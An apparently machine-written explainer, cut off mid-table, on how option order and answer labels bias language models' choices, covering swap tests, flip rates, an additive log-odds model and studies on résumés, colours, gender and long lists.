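# Position, Option-Order and Label Biases in the Choices of Language Models

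## How a language model picks from a list, and how an order effect is measured

A language model often has to choose from a list, for example to answer an exam question, pick the better of two essays or decide which product to buy. The choice should depend on the content of the options, but their order and the letters or numbers attached to them also affect it, so the same model may choose differently when the options are reordered. Researchers use several names for this, including position bias, selection bias and order sensitivity, which do not always mean the same thing.

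Suppose a language model is asked to choose between two portfolios. Option A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation (a measure of risk) of 10%, while option B has 12% and 20%. The model answers "A". When the question is repeated with the portfolios swapped, it answers "A" again. It has now picked each portfolio once, so its answers don't show which one it prefers. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), the source of this example, tested seven open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download and inspect. Each model was given 180 pairs that traded return against risk, with each pair shown in both orders. On 14% of the pairs, the model gave the same letter both times.

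### From the list to a letter

The model processes the question and its options as one sequence of tokens, which are the words, word fragments and punctuation marks in its fixed vocabulary. The portfolio question ends with the cue "I choose Option". The model then computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary as the possible next token. Its choice between the two options depends on the logits of "A" and "B".

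A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum over all tokens:

P(token i) = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's sampling is. The odds between two labels depend only on the gap between their logits. If "A" leads "B" by 1 and the other tokens are negligible, the model answers "A" 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. As the temperature falls towards zero, the share rises towards 100%. Temperature cannot change which label leads. It only changes how often the other one gets through. (In practice even temperature zero leaves a little variation, as Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, observed in every model they tested.)

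Reading off the two logits is slightly more complicated than this suggests. Some probability goes to tokens that are not among the options, and in the portfolio task Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability there. Many vocabularies also have two tokens for "A", one with a leading space and one without, and Buchanan and Foster add the variants together. *Mind the Gap* (2025) scored models on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and found that changing only whether the space was part of the letter's token changed which model scored highest.

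The description so far assumes that the model answers immediately. A model can also write out its reasoning before naming a letter, which is called chain of thought. The final letter still comes from logits and softmax, but the logits now also depend on the written reasoning. Option order can therefore affect both the reasoning and the choice of letter, and a test of immediate answers measures only the effect on the letter.

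### Positions, labels and flips

An option is one of the alternatives, identified by its content. Its position is its place in the list as the model reads it, and its label is the letter, number or other symbol attached to it. An order effect is any change in the choice caused by reordering the same options. Position bias is a systematic preference for a particular place in the list, regardless of which option is there. Primacy is position bias toward the first place, and recency is position bias toward the last. Label bias is a systematic preference for a particular symbol, regardless of which option it is attached to.

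In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) asked Phi-3-mini, a small open-weight model, which type of energy a radiator gives off: heat, light, solar or electrical. They rotated the list so that each answer appeared once under each letter. The model answered "A" all four times, so it was right only when A was heat. In the other three orderings, it gave heat 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability and the option at A 56%, 56% and 68%, so it had some knowledge of the right answer. Because the letters stayed in alphabetical order, we cannot tell from this example whether the model favoured the first position or the letter A. Distinguishing the two requires experiments that vary letter and position separately.

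With two options, the basic way to measure an order effect is the swap test, which means asking the same question in both orders and comparing the choices. A single order can't separate a lean towards a position from a real preference. Randomising the order is not enough either. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), which re-examines experiments on whether models favour text written by models, points out that a chooser that always takes the first text scores 50% on any comparison, the same as a chooser with no preference. Across 27 runs, order decided the choice on between 8% and 84% of items, with a median of 40%.

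The flip rate generalises the swap test to the share of questions on which the chosen *option* changes under at least one reordering. A model that always answers "A" therefore counts as flipping, because reordering changes which option A holds. The rate depends on how many orderings the tester tries. Four options have 24 permutations, but most studies use fewer, often the four cyclic ones that Ok and colleagues used on the radiator question. A flip rate from those four is a lower bound on the rate over all 24.

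The flip rate also depends on accuracy, because a question that flips must yield at least one wrong answer. For K options and an average accuracy of a over the cyclic orderings, the flip rate cannot exceed K(1 − a). For example, a model that is right 95% of the time on four-option questions can flip on at most 20% of them.

A model that samples its answers may choose a different option even when the order stays the same, so flips also need to be checked against this noise. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a test on replications of political science studies, repeated 493 requests word for word, and the same option won 98.6% of the time. Swapping the order changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another, well above the rate from repetition alone.

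### Two simpler measures

Those two flip rates are nearly equal, but the model favoured the second statement in the first study and showed almost no preference for either position in the other. A flip rate doesn't show which position a model favours. Measuring that requires the share of choices that go to the first position, counted over a balanced set of orderings in which every option appears in every position equally often. Without position bias, this share is 50% for two options and 25% for four. Yin and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether Aqua Mist or Soft Sky Blue was the better colour for a child's room, 50 times in each order at temperature 1, and it chose the first-named colour 98% of the time.

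The first-place share can also be the same for models that behave differently. If a model flips on 40% of two-option questions and takes the first place in three quarters of those, its first-place share is 60%. A model that flips on only 20% of questions, but always towards the first place, has the same share. Ok and colleagues prove that, in general, under balanced orderings, the unevenness of the choices across places equals the flip rate multiplied by the unevenness among the flipping questions alone. They recommend reporting both factors. This seems right, since quite different models can match on either one alone.

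A third measure, the accuracy gap, applies to questions with right answers. The tester scores the model with the right answer first on every question, then with it second on every question, and so on through the list. The gap is the best score minus the worst. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured this gap on all 57 subjects of MMLU. When the models answered immediately, with no examples in the prompt, the gap was 15.3 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. With five worked examples, Qwen3-1.7B's gap grew to 56.9 points, and GPT-5.2's was 2.2.

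The accuracy gap between orderings matters most to anyone comparing exam scores, but it misses much of the effect of reordering. For example, when a model switches from one wrong answer to another, that counts as a flip but leaves its accuracy unchanged. Under cyclic orderings, the gap can never exceed the flip rate and can be far smaller.

### A position bonus plus a difference in value

For two options, a short equation ties these measures together. It works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Even odds give 0, and 73% gives about 1. The additive model is:

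log-odds that the first-listed option wins = b + s × (value of first − value of second)

The position bonus b is positive when the model leans towards the first position and negative when it leans towards the second. The scale s sets how strongly a difference in value affects the choice. Without b, the equation is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way since the 1950s to turn paired comparisons into scores. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the equation for models that judge other models' answers, and traces the order term to Davidson and Beaver (1977). *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) includes the same constant for the answer shown first, and Buchanan and Foster fit such a constant directly to the gap between the logits of "A" and "B".

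The example below shows how the model behaves at temperature 1 when the bonus is 1.0 and option X has a scaled advantage of 0.4 over its rival Y.

| Order | Log-odds of the first place | First place wins | X wins | Choice at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, then Y | 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4 | 80% | 80% | X |
| Y, then X | 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 65% | 35% | Y |

The model prefers X, but X still loses about two times in three when it is listed second. The first-place share over both orders is 72%. At temperature zero the first place wins every time, because its log-odds are positive in both orders, so the answers don't reveal the preference for X. The preference can still be recovered from the log-odds. Half the difference between 1.4 and 0.6 is X's advantage of 0.4, and half their sum is the first-place bonus of 1.0. (Averaging the *probabilities* over the two orders does not recover the 0.4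 exactly.) If X's advantage were 1.4, X would win from either place at temperature zero, because order decides the zero-temperature choice if and only if the bonus is larger than the scaled advantage.

When two options are equally good, a bonus of 1.0 for the first means the model picks it 73% of the time. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *OSCAR* that the judge model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first response in more than 99% of its judgments on swapped pairs. Under the additive model, a rate that high requires a bonus of at least 4.6.

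The raw bonus can mislead because models differ greatly in scale, which is how strongly their logits respond to the options' values. In the portfolio task, Llama 3.1 8B had the smallest bonus of the seven open-weight models, 0.17, while Qwen 3 14B had 1.38. But Llama's logits also barely responded to the portfolios. Dividing each bonus by the model's scale converts it to percentage points of expected return, with the risk term held fixed. First place was equivalent to about 4.5 extra points for Llama and 2.2 for Qwen.

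A model's bonus can also change with the questions it is asked. For Qwen 3 8B, Buchanan and Foster estimated a bonus of +0.30 on one set of portfolio pairs and −0.97 on another set from the same grid, so the direction reversed. An estimated bonus is best read as an average over the questions used to estimate it.

The same caution applies to the effect of written reasoning, on which the evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the accuracy gap for most models, from 12.1 points to 2.7 for Qwen3-235B. They call models with a built-in thinking mode nearly immune. Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain themselves before choosing a portfolio, and the bonus grew in size in all four, from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B. The models' scales also grew, but not enough to account for the larger bonuses. One likely reason for the disagreement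 is that an exam question has a correct answer that can be found by reasoning, unlike a choice between risk and return.

Order can also affect a model's choice when a task has a right answer. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked recent models to tell an original machine-learning research design from a copy with a planted flaw, and the models often found the original in one order but not in the other. Even when they were right in both orders, several reasoned for longer and reported less confidence when the original came second, a difference that none of the three measures would capture.

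### A different problem: facts lost in long documents

"Position bias" also has an older meaning. When a prompt contains many long documents and only one holds the answer, models tend to do worse if that document is in the middle, an effect known as "lost in the middle". Li and colleagues tested both kinds of bias. With 20 documents per question, most models did best when the key document came near the beginning or the end, but with short answer options, the first place generally did best. The document task requires a model to find a fact among irrelevant text, so a miss is a failure of retrieval, whereas choosing from a list requires it to weigh options that are usually short and close to the question.

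## Preference for a label and preference for a place

Phi-3-mini's "A" answers to the radiator question could come from a preference for the letter, a preference for the first position, or an effect of earlier options on how the model reads later ones. Most language models read from left to right, so they read the first option with no other options as context and the fourth with three.

Larger studies can have the same problem. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites work by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues in which 43 models favoured "A" even when the options came in random order. Randomising the order rules out the options' contents as the cause, but if the letters stayed in alphabetical order, the result could come from a preference for either the letter "A" or the first position.

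The bonus that Buchanan and Foster estimated also doesn't separate position from label, because a single constant in their equation covers both the first position and the letter A. They also offered models the same portfolio under both letters, so each letter should get half the probability. This check had one of the two weakest results among their six consistency checks, but a failure doesn't show whether the letter or the position is responsible.

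Rotating the list also doesn't separate the effect of an option's position from the effect of the options before it. Only one rotation of heat, light, solar and electrical puts solar third, and in that rotation it follows heat and light. If a model picks solar less often there, a tester can't tell which effect is responsible. Separating them takes at least three options, and orderings beyond the rotations.

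### Ways to separate them

The table shows how researchers have changed the list to separate these explanations, using the radiator question as the example.

| Design | What the model reads | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary list | A heat, B light, C solar, D electrical | It doesn't: letter and position always match |
| Shuffled letters | C heat, A light, D solar, B electrical | A letter preference moves with the letter, and a position preference stays put |
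| No letters | heat, light, solar, electrical | Any preference that remains can't come from letters |
| Rare symbols | œ heat, § light, ü solar, З electrical | The labels have no familiar order, though the model may still prefer one of them |
| Reversed numbers | 4 heat, 3 light, 2 solar, 1 electrical | A preference for small numbers now points to the end of the list |
| Identical options | C heat, A heat, D heat, B heat | The contents give no reason to choose, so only letter and position are left |

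Using identical options separates the two preferences most cleanly, because the earlier options can't differ in content either. *Maya a1* (2026) used this design on a decision model that, unlike ordinary language models, does not produce its answer token by token. With 12 identical options and randomly assigned letters, about 11% of the probability would have had to shift to make the positions equal, and about 7% to make the letters equal. With three options, both figures were about 6%. The model had separate preferences for position and letter, and they were similar in size. Results for ordinary language models are less clear.

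### The case for labels

The claim that labels matter more than positions comes from Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. They tested 20 models on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and a third multiple-choice set on everyday knowledge. For the open-weight models, they took the letter with the highest probability as the answer.

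The researchers drew 1,000 MMLU questions on which each letter was correct 250 times. LLaMA-30B, an early open-weight model, chose A, B, C and D on 34.6%, 27.3%, 22.3% and 15.8% of the questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the commercial model then behind ChatGPT, leaned towards C, choosing the four letters on 22.5%, 25.6%, 32.3% and 19.6%. These leanings had a large effect on scores. LLaMA-30B trailed GPT-3.5-Turbo by 14 points with the answers in their original order, but led by 68.2% to 65.3% when the researchers moved every correct answer to A.

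Counting how often a model picks each letter reveals a preference only if each letter is correct equally often. For other cases, Zheng and colleagues computed the recall of each letter and took the standard deviation across letters. The recall of A, for example, is the share of questions with A as the correct answer that the model gets right. This recall spread is zero if the model does equally well whichever letter is correct, and it grows as the model favours some letters over others.

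They then shuffled the letters while leaving the contents in place, and in a separate test removed the letters altogether. The results for GPT-3.5-Turbo were:

| Labels | Recall spread, MMLU | Accuracy, MMLU | Recall spread, ARC | Accuracy, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D in order | 5.5 | 67.2% | 3.3 | 84.3% |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9% | 3.7 | 80.3% |
| Letters removed | 1.0 | 66.7% | 0.6 | 84.9% |
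| 1, 2, 3, 4 in order | 3.8 | 65.8% | 2.1 | 82.3% |

If GPT-3.5-Turbo had favoured certain positions, shuffling should have shrunk the spread, because each letter then appeared in every position. The spread barely moved. Removing the letters nearly eliminated it. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the main cause was what they call token bias, meaning that the model gives some letters extra probability before it takes the contents into account. (Their correction method, PriDe, removes label and position preferences together and so doesn't need to tell them apart.)

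The conclusion holds for most of the 20 models, but not all. Without letters, the spread remained pronounced in LLaMA-30B, Vicuna-33B and Falcon-40B, and it rose slightly in Llama 2 13B and 70B on MMLU and ARC. One explanation is that the label and position preferences of these two Llama 2 models opposed each other, so removing the letters exposed the position preference. Models of different sizes from the same family, trained on the same data, also favoured different letters. LLaMA-30B avoided C when given no worked examples but favoured it when given five.

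### Doubts about the evidence

Removing the letters changes both what the model sees and how it answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo had to write out the whole option, and for the open-weight models the researchers compared how probable each option's text was. If a model, when unsure, tends to name the label of whichever option comes first, it has a position preference, but that preference could also disappear once the model stops answering with labels.

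*When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the bias depends heavily on how the model answers. The paper examines how small changes to a test affect the ranking of 11 open-weight models. In one version, the researchers left the letters in the prompt but scored the text of each option instead of its letter. The recall spread on MMLU fell in nine of the 11 models, and for the chat version of Llama 2 7B it dropped from 16.1 to 3.5. Much of the bias can therefore disappear while the letters are still visible, which fits the idea that it arises when the model has to produce a letter. This also makes the drop Zheng and colleagues saw weaker evidence about whether models prefer letters or positions than it first appears.

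That leaves the shuffle as the better test, but Alzahrani and colleagues found it inconclusive. They moved whole lines, so each option kept its letter but changed position, whereas Zheng and colleagues had moved only the letters. The spread rose in five models and fell in six. In Llama 2 7B it rose from 8.5 to 23.7, and in the chat version of Llama 2 70B it fell from 11.0 to 1.9. Accuracy fell in all 11 models, perhaps because a list lettered B, D, A, C is unusual text. These mixed results make it hard to conclude that position generally has only a small effect.

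They instead replaced A to D with rare symbols that have no natural order (œ, §, the Cyrillic letter З and ü), hoping to separate a preference for positions from a preference for familiar labels. But the symbols were not neutral. Across all of MMLU, the spread increased in every model, though by only a hundredth of a point in Llama 2 70B. In phi-2, a small model, it jumped from 4.0 to 39.1. Phi-2's accuracy also fell to 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so it may have largely stopped matching the symbols to the options.

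Alzahrani and colleagues then shuffled the rare symbols but kept the contents in place, using three MMLU subjects. This cut the spread from 41.9 to 12.4 for phi-2 but raised it from 25.8 to 28.6 for Llama 2 7B. Small changes in this test mean little because the three subjects have about 300 questions in total, or roughly 75 per label, and at 35% accuracy chance alone would produce a spread of about 5 points. The researchers concluded that models prefer some symbols to others, but they could not measure how much labels and positions each contribute.

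### Varying order and labels independently

A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of several changes, can measure the contributions of label and place separately. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, ran one on the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at temperature zero. They showed the model three sets of five items, such as countries, and asked whether the second or the third set was closer to the first. When the sets were labeled with letters, the choice was between B and C.

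For each triplet of sets, they varied five things:

- whether the labels were letters or the symbols #, % and *
- which of the two labels came first
- which of the two sets came first
- whether the question asked for the closer set or the farther one
- whether GPT-4 had to explain its answer

This gives 32 prompts per triplet and 5,760 in all. GPT-4 chose the first-listed option 63% of the time. When the labels were letters, it chose B over C 74% of the time.

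The averages become more informative when split by type of label. With letters, the first option won only 53.55% of the time, while B won 74.27%. Let p be the share of choices that go to the first option when its label is B, and q the share when its label is C. Then (p + q)/2 = 53.55% and (p + 1 − q)/2 = 74.27%, which gives p = 78% and q = 29%. With symbols, the first option won 73.35% of the time and % beat * 54.16% of the time, and the same calculation gives the second row below. (The results are approximate, because GPT-4 failed to answer about 5% of the prompts.)

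| Labels | First option wins, usual label order (B or % first) | First option wins, labels swapped (C or * first) |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 78% | 29% |
| Symbols | 78% | 69% |

GPT-4 mostly followed the label when the options were marked with letters, and the position when they were marked with symbols. Swapping the labels reveals this difference, which a tester who kept to the usual label order would miss because the result is 78% in both cases. In the additive model, with a second bonus added for the label, the letter B added about 1.1 to the log-odds and the first position about 0.2. With symbols, the label added about 0.2 and the position about 1.0. Replacing letters with symbols therefore didn't make GPT-4 less biased overall. Brucks and Toubia suggest that the model relies more on order when labels are weak cues.

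The trade-off did not appear in other models. Llama 3.1 chose "B" 76.70% of the time and "%" 76.73% of the time, so using symbols did not weaken its label preference. GPT-3's preference was stronger with symbols: it chose "%" 77% of the time and "B" 64% of the time.

The wording of the question also mattered. GPT-4 chose B on 80% of prompts that asked for the closer set and 69% of those that asked for the farther one. Brucks and Toubia suggest that the model may treat the label as part of the content, since B is nearer to A in the alphabet than C is. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 would then have favoured C when asked for the farther set. Most of the preference therefore seems to be for the letter itself, at least in this task. GPT-4 chose B 92% of the time when the label, the position and the wording all favoured it.

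Asking for an explanation reduced GPT-4's preference for B from 79% to 70% and its preference for the first option from 68% to 58%. In GPT-3, the same request strengthened the preference for the first option.

A second experiment tested whether models treat order and labels as information. People often list the most important item first, so a model might reasonably take an early position as a hint, in which case saying that the order is random should weaken the effect. Brucks and Toubia told GPT-4 in one condition that they had randomised both the order and the labels, and in another that they had chosen them. GPT-4 picked the first option 64% of the time when told the order was random and 65% when told it was chosen, and its preference for B hardly changed either. Llama 3.1 began to favour the second option with either statement added. Zheng and colleagues had also told GPT-3.5-Turbo that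 the options were in random order, and its recall spread on MMLU rose slightly, from 5.5 to 6.1.

### Position preferences without the help of labels

Lists with many numbered options give clearer evidence of a preference for position. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave open-weight models up to 160 options and found that the models favoured options near the start more as the list grew. On a medical diagnosis task with 160 options, Llama 3.1 8B chose from the first fifth of the list 81% of the time, although the correct answers were spread evenly.

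Early options normally have small numbers, so the drift could have come from a preference for small numbers. To check, Lin and colleagues reversed the numbering so that the first option had the largest number and the last had 1. A preference for small numbers would have moved the choices to the end of the list, but the choices still concentrated at the start, on the diagnosis task and two others. The models may still have favoured some numbers over others, but that can't explain the drift.

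The reversed numbering doesn't separate the effect of an option's position from the effect of the options before it. Lin and colleagues came closer by keeping the wrong options fixed and inserting the correct answer at different points. The later they inserted it, the more often the model stuck with the wrong option that had scored highest before the insertion. This could mean that the model tends to keep an early favourite, or just that it is less likely to choose options in late positions, since an answer inserted later has both a later position and more options before it.

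Removing option letters can also strengthen a position preference. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, asked ten models to write multiple-choice questions and recorded where each model put the correct answer. The models therefore set the order themselves instead of choosing among given options. DeepSeek-Reasoner put the correct answer first 29% of the time with letters and 55% without them. The share rose in nine of the ten models, and across all ten the odds of the correct answer coming first rose by 76%. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which stayed at 11% and, without letters, put the correct answer third almost half the time.

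Zheng and colleagues found what looks like the opposite, but on a different task. A model writing a question without letters may write the correct answer first and then invent the wrong ones, while a lettered template may prompt it to vary the correct answer's position. A habit of writing the correct answer first need not affect how the same model picks from a list that someone else wrote. The experiment does show that letters can reduce a position preference as well as create a label preference.

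### Which claims hold generally

There is good evidence that models prefer both certain labels and certain places. Both preferences appeared in all three models that Brucks and Toubia tested, and in the decision model with identical options. No set of labels can be assumed to be neutral, because numbers, punctuation marks and rare characters all left some bias and often made it worse.

Labels matter more than positions only for some models and tasks. They do for GPT-3.5-Turbo on exam questions and for GPT-4 when choosing between B and C, but not for GPT-4 with symbols, and probably not for long numbered lists. It is even harder to predict which letter a model favours, because this can change with model size or a few worked examples. Most experiments that shuffle labels used models from 2023 and 2024, so it is largely unknown how the two preferences compare in current models. Swapping the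 labels and the contents separately shows how they compare for a particular model and prompt. With two options, this takes four prompts instead of two.

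## Which place is favoured, and how strongly

Different models favour different positions. In the 27 runs that *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* re-examined, the share of choices going to the first text ranged from 11% (GPT-3.5 on film summaries) to 92% (Llama 3.1 70B on product descriptions). The result can also change between runs of the same model on the same task. A second run of the GPT-3.5 comparison on the same day gave 49% instead of 11%.

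Many models show only a weak preference for either position when choosing between two options. *PerSo* (2026), a test of social intelligence, tested 15 models on choosing between two persuaders shown in random order. Twelve chose the first between 45% and 58% of the time. Gemma-27B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the second 60% to 65.5% of the time.

Preferences are easier to see when a model has little else to go on. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, gave 19 models the four answer options for each of a set of questions from a Ukrainian exam for judges, but hid the questions. The test used 8,128 questions, after Ovcharov dropped those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could often answer correctly from the options alone. The table shows how often seven of the models chose each letter.

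| Model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 0% | 7% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2% | 59% | 29% | 10% |
| Ministral 8B | 2% | 25% | 45% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 20% | 30% | 42% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 | 24% | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28% | 26% | 26% | 20% |
| *Correct answers* | 29% | 25% | 24% | 22% |

Llama 3.1 8B is unusual in choosing A so often. Fourteen of the 19 models chose A 17% of the time or less, although A was correct on 29% of the items. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the opposite, a lean towards A, in 43 earlier models.

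GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro spread their choices almost evenly. They also picked the right answer about half the time without seeing the question, so they had less need to guess. But gpt-oss-120b was right on just 27% of the items, and its choices were at least as even. Having less need to guess therefore can't be the only explanation for an even spread.

Letters and positions match in this test, so Ovcharov repeated part of it with Cyrillic letters and with digits. Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option 9% to 10% of the time with all three kinds of label. It chose the last option 42% of the time with Latin letters, 48% with Cyrillic and 31% with digits. Its avoidance of the first place therefore doesn't depend on the letter A, while its pull towards the last place depends partly on the labels. (The labels always ran in their usual order, so a dislike of whatever label opens a sequence would look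 the same.)

### Good options and poor ones

The direction of the bias can also depend on how good the options are. Yin and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to choose the strongest of several résumés and the best paint colour for a child's room. The résumés were for mechanical engineers, nurses, journalists and estate agents. The researchers sorted the options into four tiers of quality, from Best to Weak for résumés and from Ideal (such as Aqua Mist) to Harsh (such as Onyx) for colours. They confirmed that each model tended to choose items from a higher tier over items from the next one down.

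Within each tier, the model chose between two or three options of similar quality, presented in every possible order. The colour question had no letters or numbers, and the model replied with the name of the colour, so label bias can't explain those results. The résumés appeared under the headings "Candidate 1" and "Candidate 2", but the model again replied with a name.

The table shows how often each model chose the first of two options at temperature 1. The researchers later added Claude 4 Sonnet, a larger and newer model, for the colours only.

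| Task and model | Top tier | Second tier | Third tier | Bottom tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés, GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Résumés, Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Résumés, Llama 3 8B | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |
| Colours, GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
| Colours, Claude 3 Haiku | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Colours, Llama 3 8B | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |
| Colours, Claude 4 Sonnet | 91% | 16% | 4% | 2% |

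In every row, the preference shifts from the earlier option in the top tier to the later one in the bottom tier, though the switch comes at different points. GPT-4o-mini always chose the first of two excellent résumés and the second of two weak ones. Averaging over the tiers would hide most of this shift, since the model's four résumé figures average 32%.

The strength of the effect is less certain than its direction. Yin and colleagues chose pairs in which the model did not consistently prefer either option, so the percentages overstate the effect for a random pair. The colour results also rest on a single pair per tier for each model, so some of the difference between tiers could come from the particular colours. The résumé results are firmer evidence, because the same shift appeared when the researchers combined results from four professions.

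With three options, a preference for the middle one appeared. The table gives the share of choices that went to the first, second and third résumé, again at temperature 1.

| Model | Best | Good | Mediocre | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90 / 9 / 1 | 8 / 86 / 6 | 2 / 92 / 6 | 3 / 82 / 15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 52 / 20 / 28 | 29 / 47 / 24 | 6 / 36 / 58 | 2 / 24 / 74 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61 / 16 / 23 | 48 / 15 / 37 | 9 / 38 / 52 | 3 / 35 / 62 |

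As quality fell, GPT-4o-mini shifted from favouring the first résumé to favouring the middle one, but it never favoured the last. With colours, however, it chose the middle one 83% of the time in the third tier and the last one 64% of the time in the bottom tier. Claude 3 Haiku showed the reverse pattern on colours, favouring the last in the third tier and the middle in the bottom tier. Llama 3 8B never favoured the middle, and at temperature zero it split its choices equally between the first and last colours in the second tier.

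Yin and colleagues suggest that a model may judge each option against a baseline learned from its training data, overrating options above the baseline and underrating those below it. This would help the first of two good options and hurt the first of two poor ones, but they note that it doesn't explain the middle preference. They also propose treating a strong preference for the first option as a sign that both options are good. This would require separate calibration for each model and task. For example, Llama 3 8B chose the first of two résumés about equally often in the top two tiers (82% and 83%), while Claude 3 Haiku chose it only 63% of the time even in the top tier.

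### Order compared with gender

To compare the size of these effects with gender bias, Yin and colleagues also paired male and female candidates. For each tier, they checked whether the model still favoured the place it had favoured when both candidates had the same gender.

| Model | Favoured place wins, same gender | Favoured place wins, mixed gender | Women chosen, mixed gender |
|---|---|---|---|
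| GPT-4o-mini | 93.6% | 92.8% | about 56% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.6% | 84.3% | about 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.2% | 86.5% | about 61% |

(For Llama 3 8B, the main text of the paper gives 72.3% for the mixed pairs, but the results for the separate tiers average to 86.5%.)

Gender shifted some choices but rarely overturned the preference for a position. The exception was Claude 3 Haiku with the best résumés. It chose the first candidate 76% of the time when she was a woman and 34% of the time when he was a man. If gender replaces value in the additive model, the bonus is about 0.2 for coming first and about 0.9 for being a woman.

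Some of the gender effect may be due to the particular names used, because each gender had only four. Claude 3 Haiku strongly favoured some names over others. In the comparisons of three résumés, it chose Christopher Taylor 62 times and Nicole Harris 8 times, while an even split would have given each name 32 wins.

In a larger study, order and gender had effects of similar size. For *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, Rozado (2026) asked 20 models to choose between two people. Twelve of the decisions were good for the person chosen, such as a promotion, a mortgage or a university place, and twelve were bad, such as a layoff, an eviction or a deportation. In the good decisions, the models chose the first candidate 57.2% of the time and the woman 56.4% of the time.

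The way each study chose its pairs probably explains much of the gap between their results. Yin and colleagues kept only pairs that were hard to separate, while Rozado used documents that could differ clearly in quality. Rozado also swapped the genders but not the order of the documents, so the study was not a swap test. If the better document happened to come first more often, that would look like an order effect. With at least 600 pairs of documents, chance is unlikely to explain all of the 7-point lean.

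In decisions with a bad outcome for the person chosen, such as a layoff or eviction, the order effect was much weaker or absent. This partly fits the results on quality, since the file of a tenant facing eviction describes someone in trouble, but the models did not switch to favouring the second candidate. Another explanation is that two tendencies cancel out. Rating the first candidate higher should lead a model to name the second for a layoff, but a tendency to name the first person would offset this. Distinguishing these explanations would require using the same documents in decisions with good and bad outcomes.

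### Longer lists

As the number of options grows, some models choose more often from the start of the list. Lin and colleagues also found this drift when they reversed the numbering. The strength of the drift varies between models. On the medical diagnosis task with 160 candidates, an even spread would give each fifth of the list about 20% of the choices. Llama 3.1 8B chose from the first fifth 81% of the time, Phi-4-mini 69% and Qwen3-30B 46%. They chose from the last fifth 1%, 3% and 9% of the time, respectively.

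Accuracy also fell as the list grew. On the same task, Phi-4-mini was right 85% of the time with 5 candidates and 9% of the time with 160. Prompt length was not the main cause. When Lin and colleagues added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text without changing the list, accuracy never changed by more than 8.5 percentage points.

A more likely cause is that the model becomes less sure of the right answer. Lin and colleagues measured the gap between the score of the correct answer and that of the strongest wrong one. When the task was to find the right passage for a question, the average gap for Qwen3-30B shrank from 1.97 to 0.80 as the list grew from 5 to 160 options. For Llama 3.1 8B it fell from 0.57 to −0.10, so the strongest wrong answer scored higher on average. In the additive model, a constant bonus for position decides more choices when the options are closer in value. The drift towards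 the front could therefore grow even if the underlying preference for early places did not.

A long list does not always produce this drift. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), models chose songs from a randomly ordered list of 48. Most spread their choices almost evenly over the positions. Only Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini favoured early positions, and the effect was modest. An even spread would also result if a model strongly preferred particular songs, because random ordering would scatter those songs over the list. In the diagnosis task, by contrast, small models had little basis for a firm choice.

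Lin and colleagues also tested a stronger model, GPT-5.4, but only for accuracy, so the results don't show whether its errors cluster near the front of the list. Its accuracy also fell as the list grew, from 98.5% with 5 diagnoses to 77.5% with 160 and 49% with 640. With 640 diagnoses, Qwen3-30B scored about 9% and the two smaller models 2% or less.

### Model size, written reasoning and language

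Bigger models should be able to answer more questions correctly and so rely less on position. Li and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with eight models, ranging from Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters) to DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion) and including GPT-5.2, whose size is not public. They measured the accuracy gap on MMLU with and without five worked examples in the prompt, in each case with and without a request for step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

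| Model | Immediate answer | Immediate, with examples | Step by step | Step by step, with examples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 20.7 |
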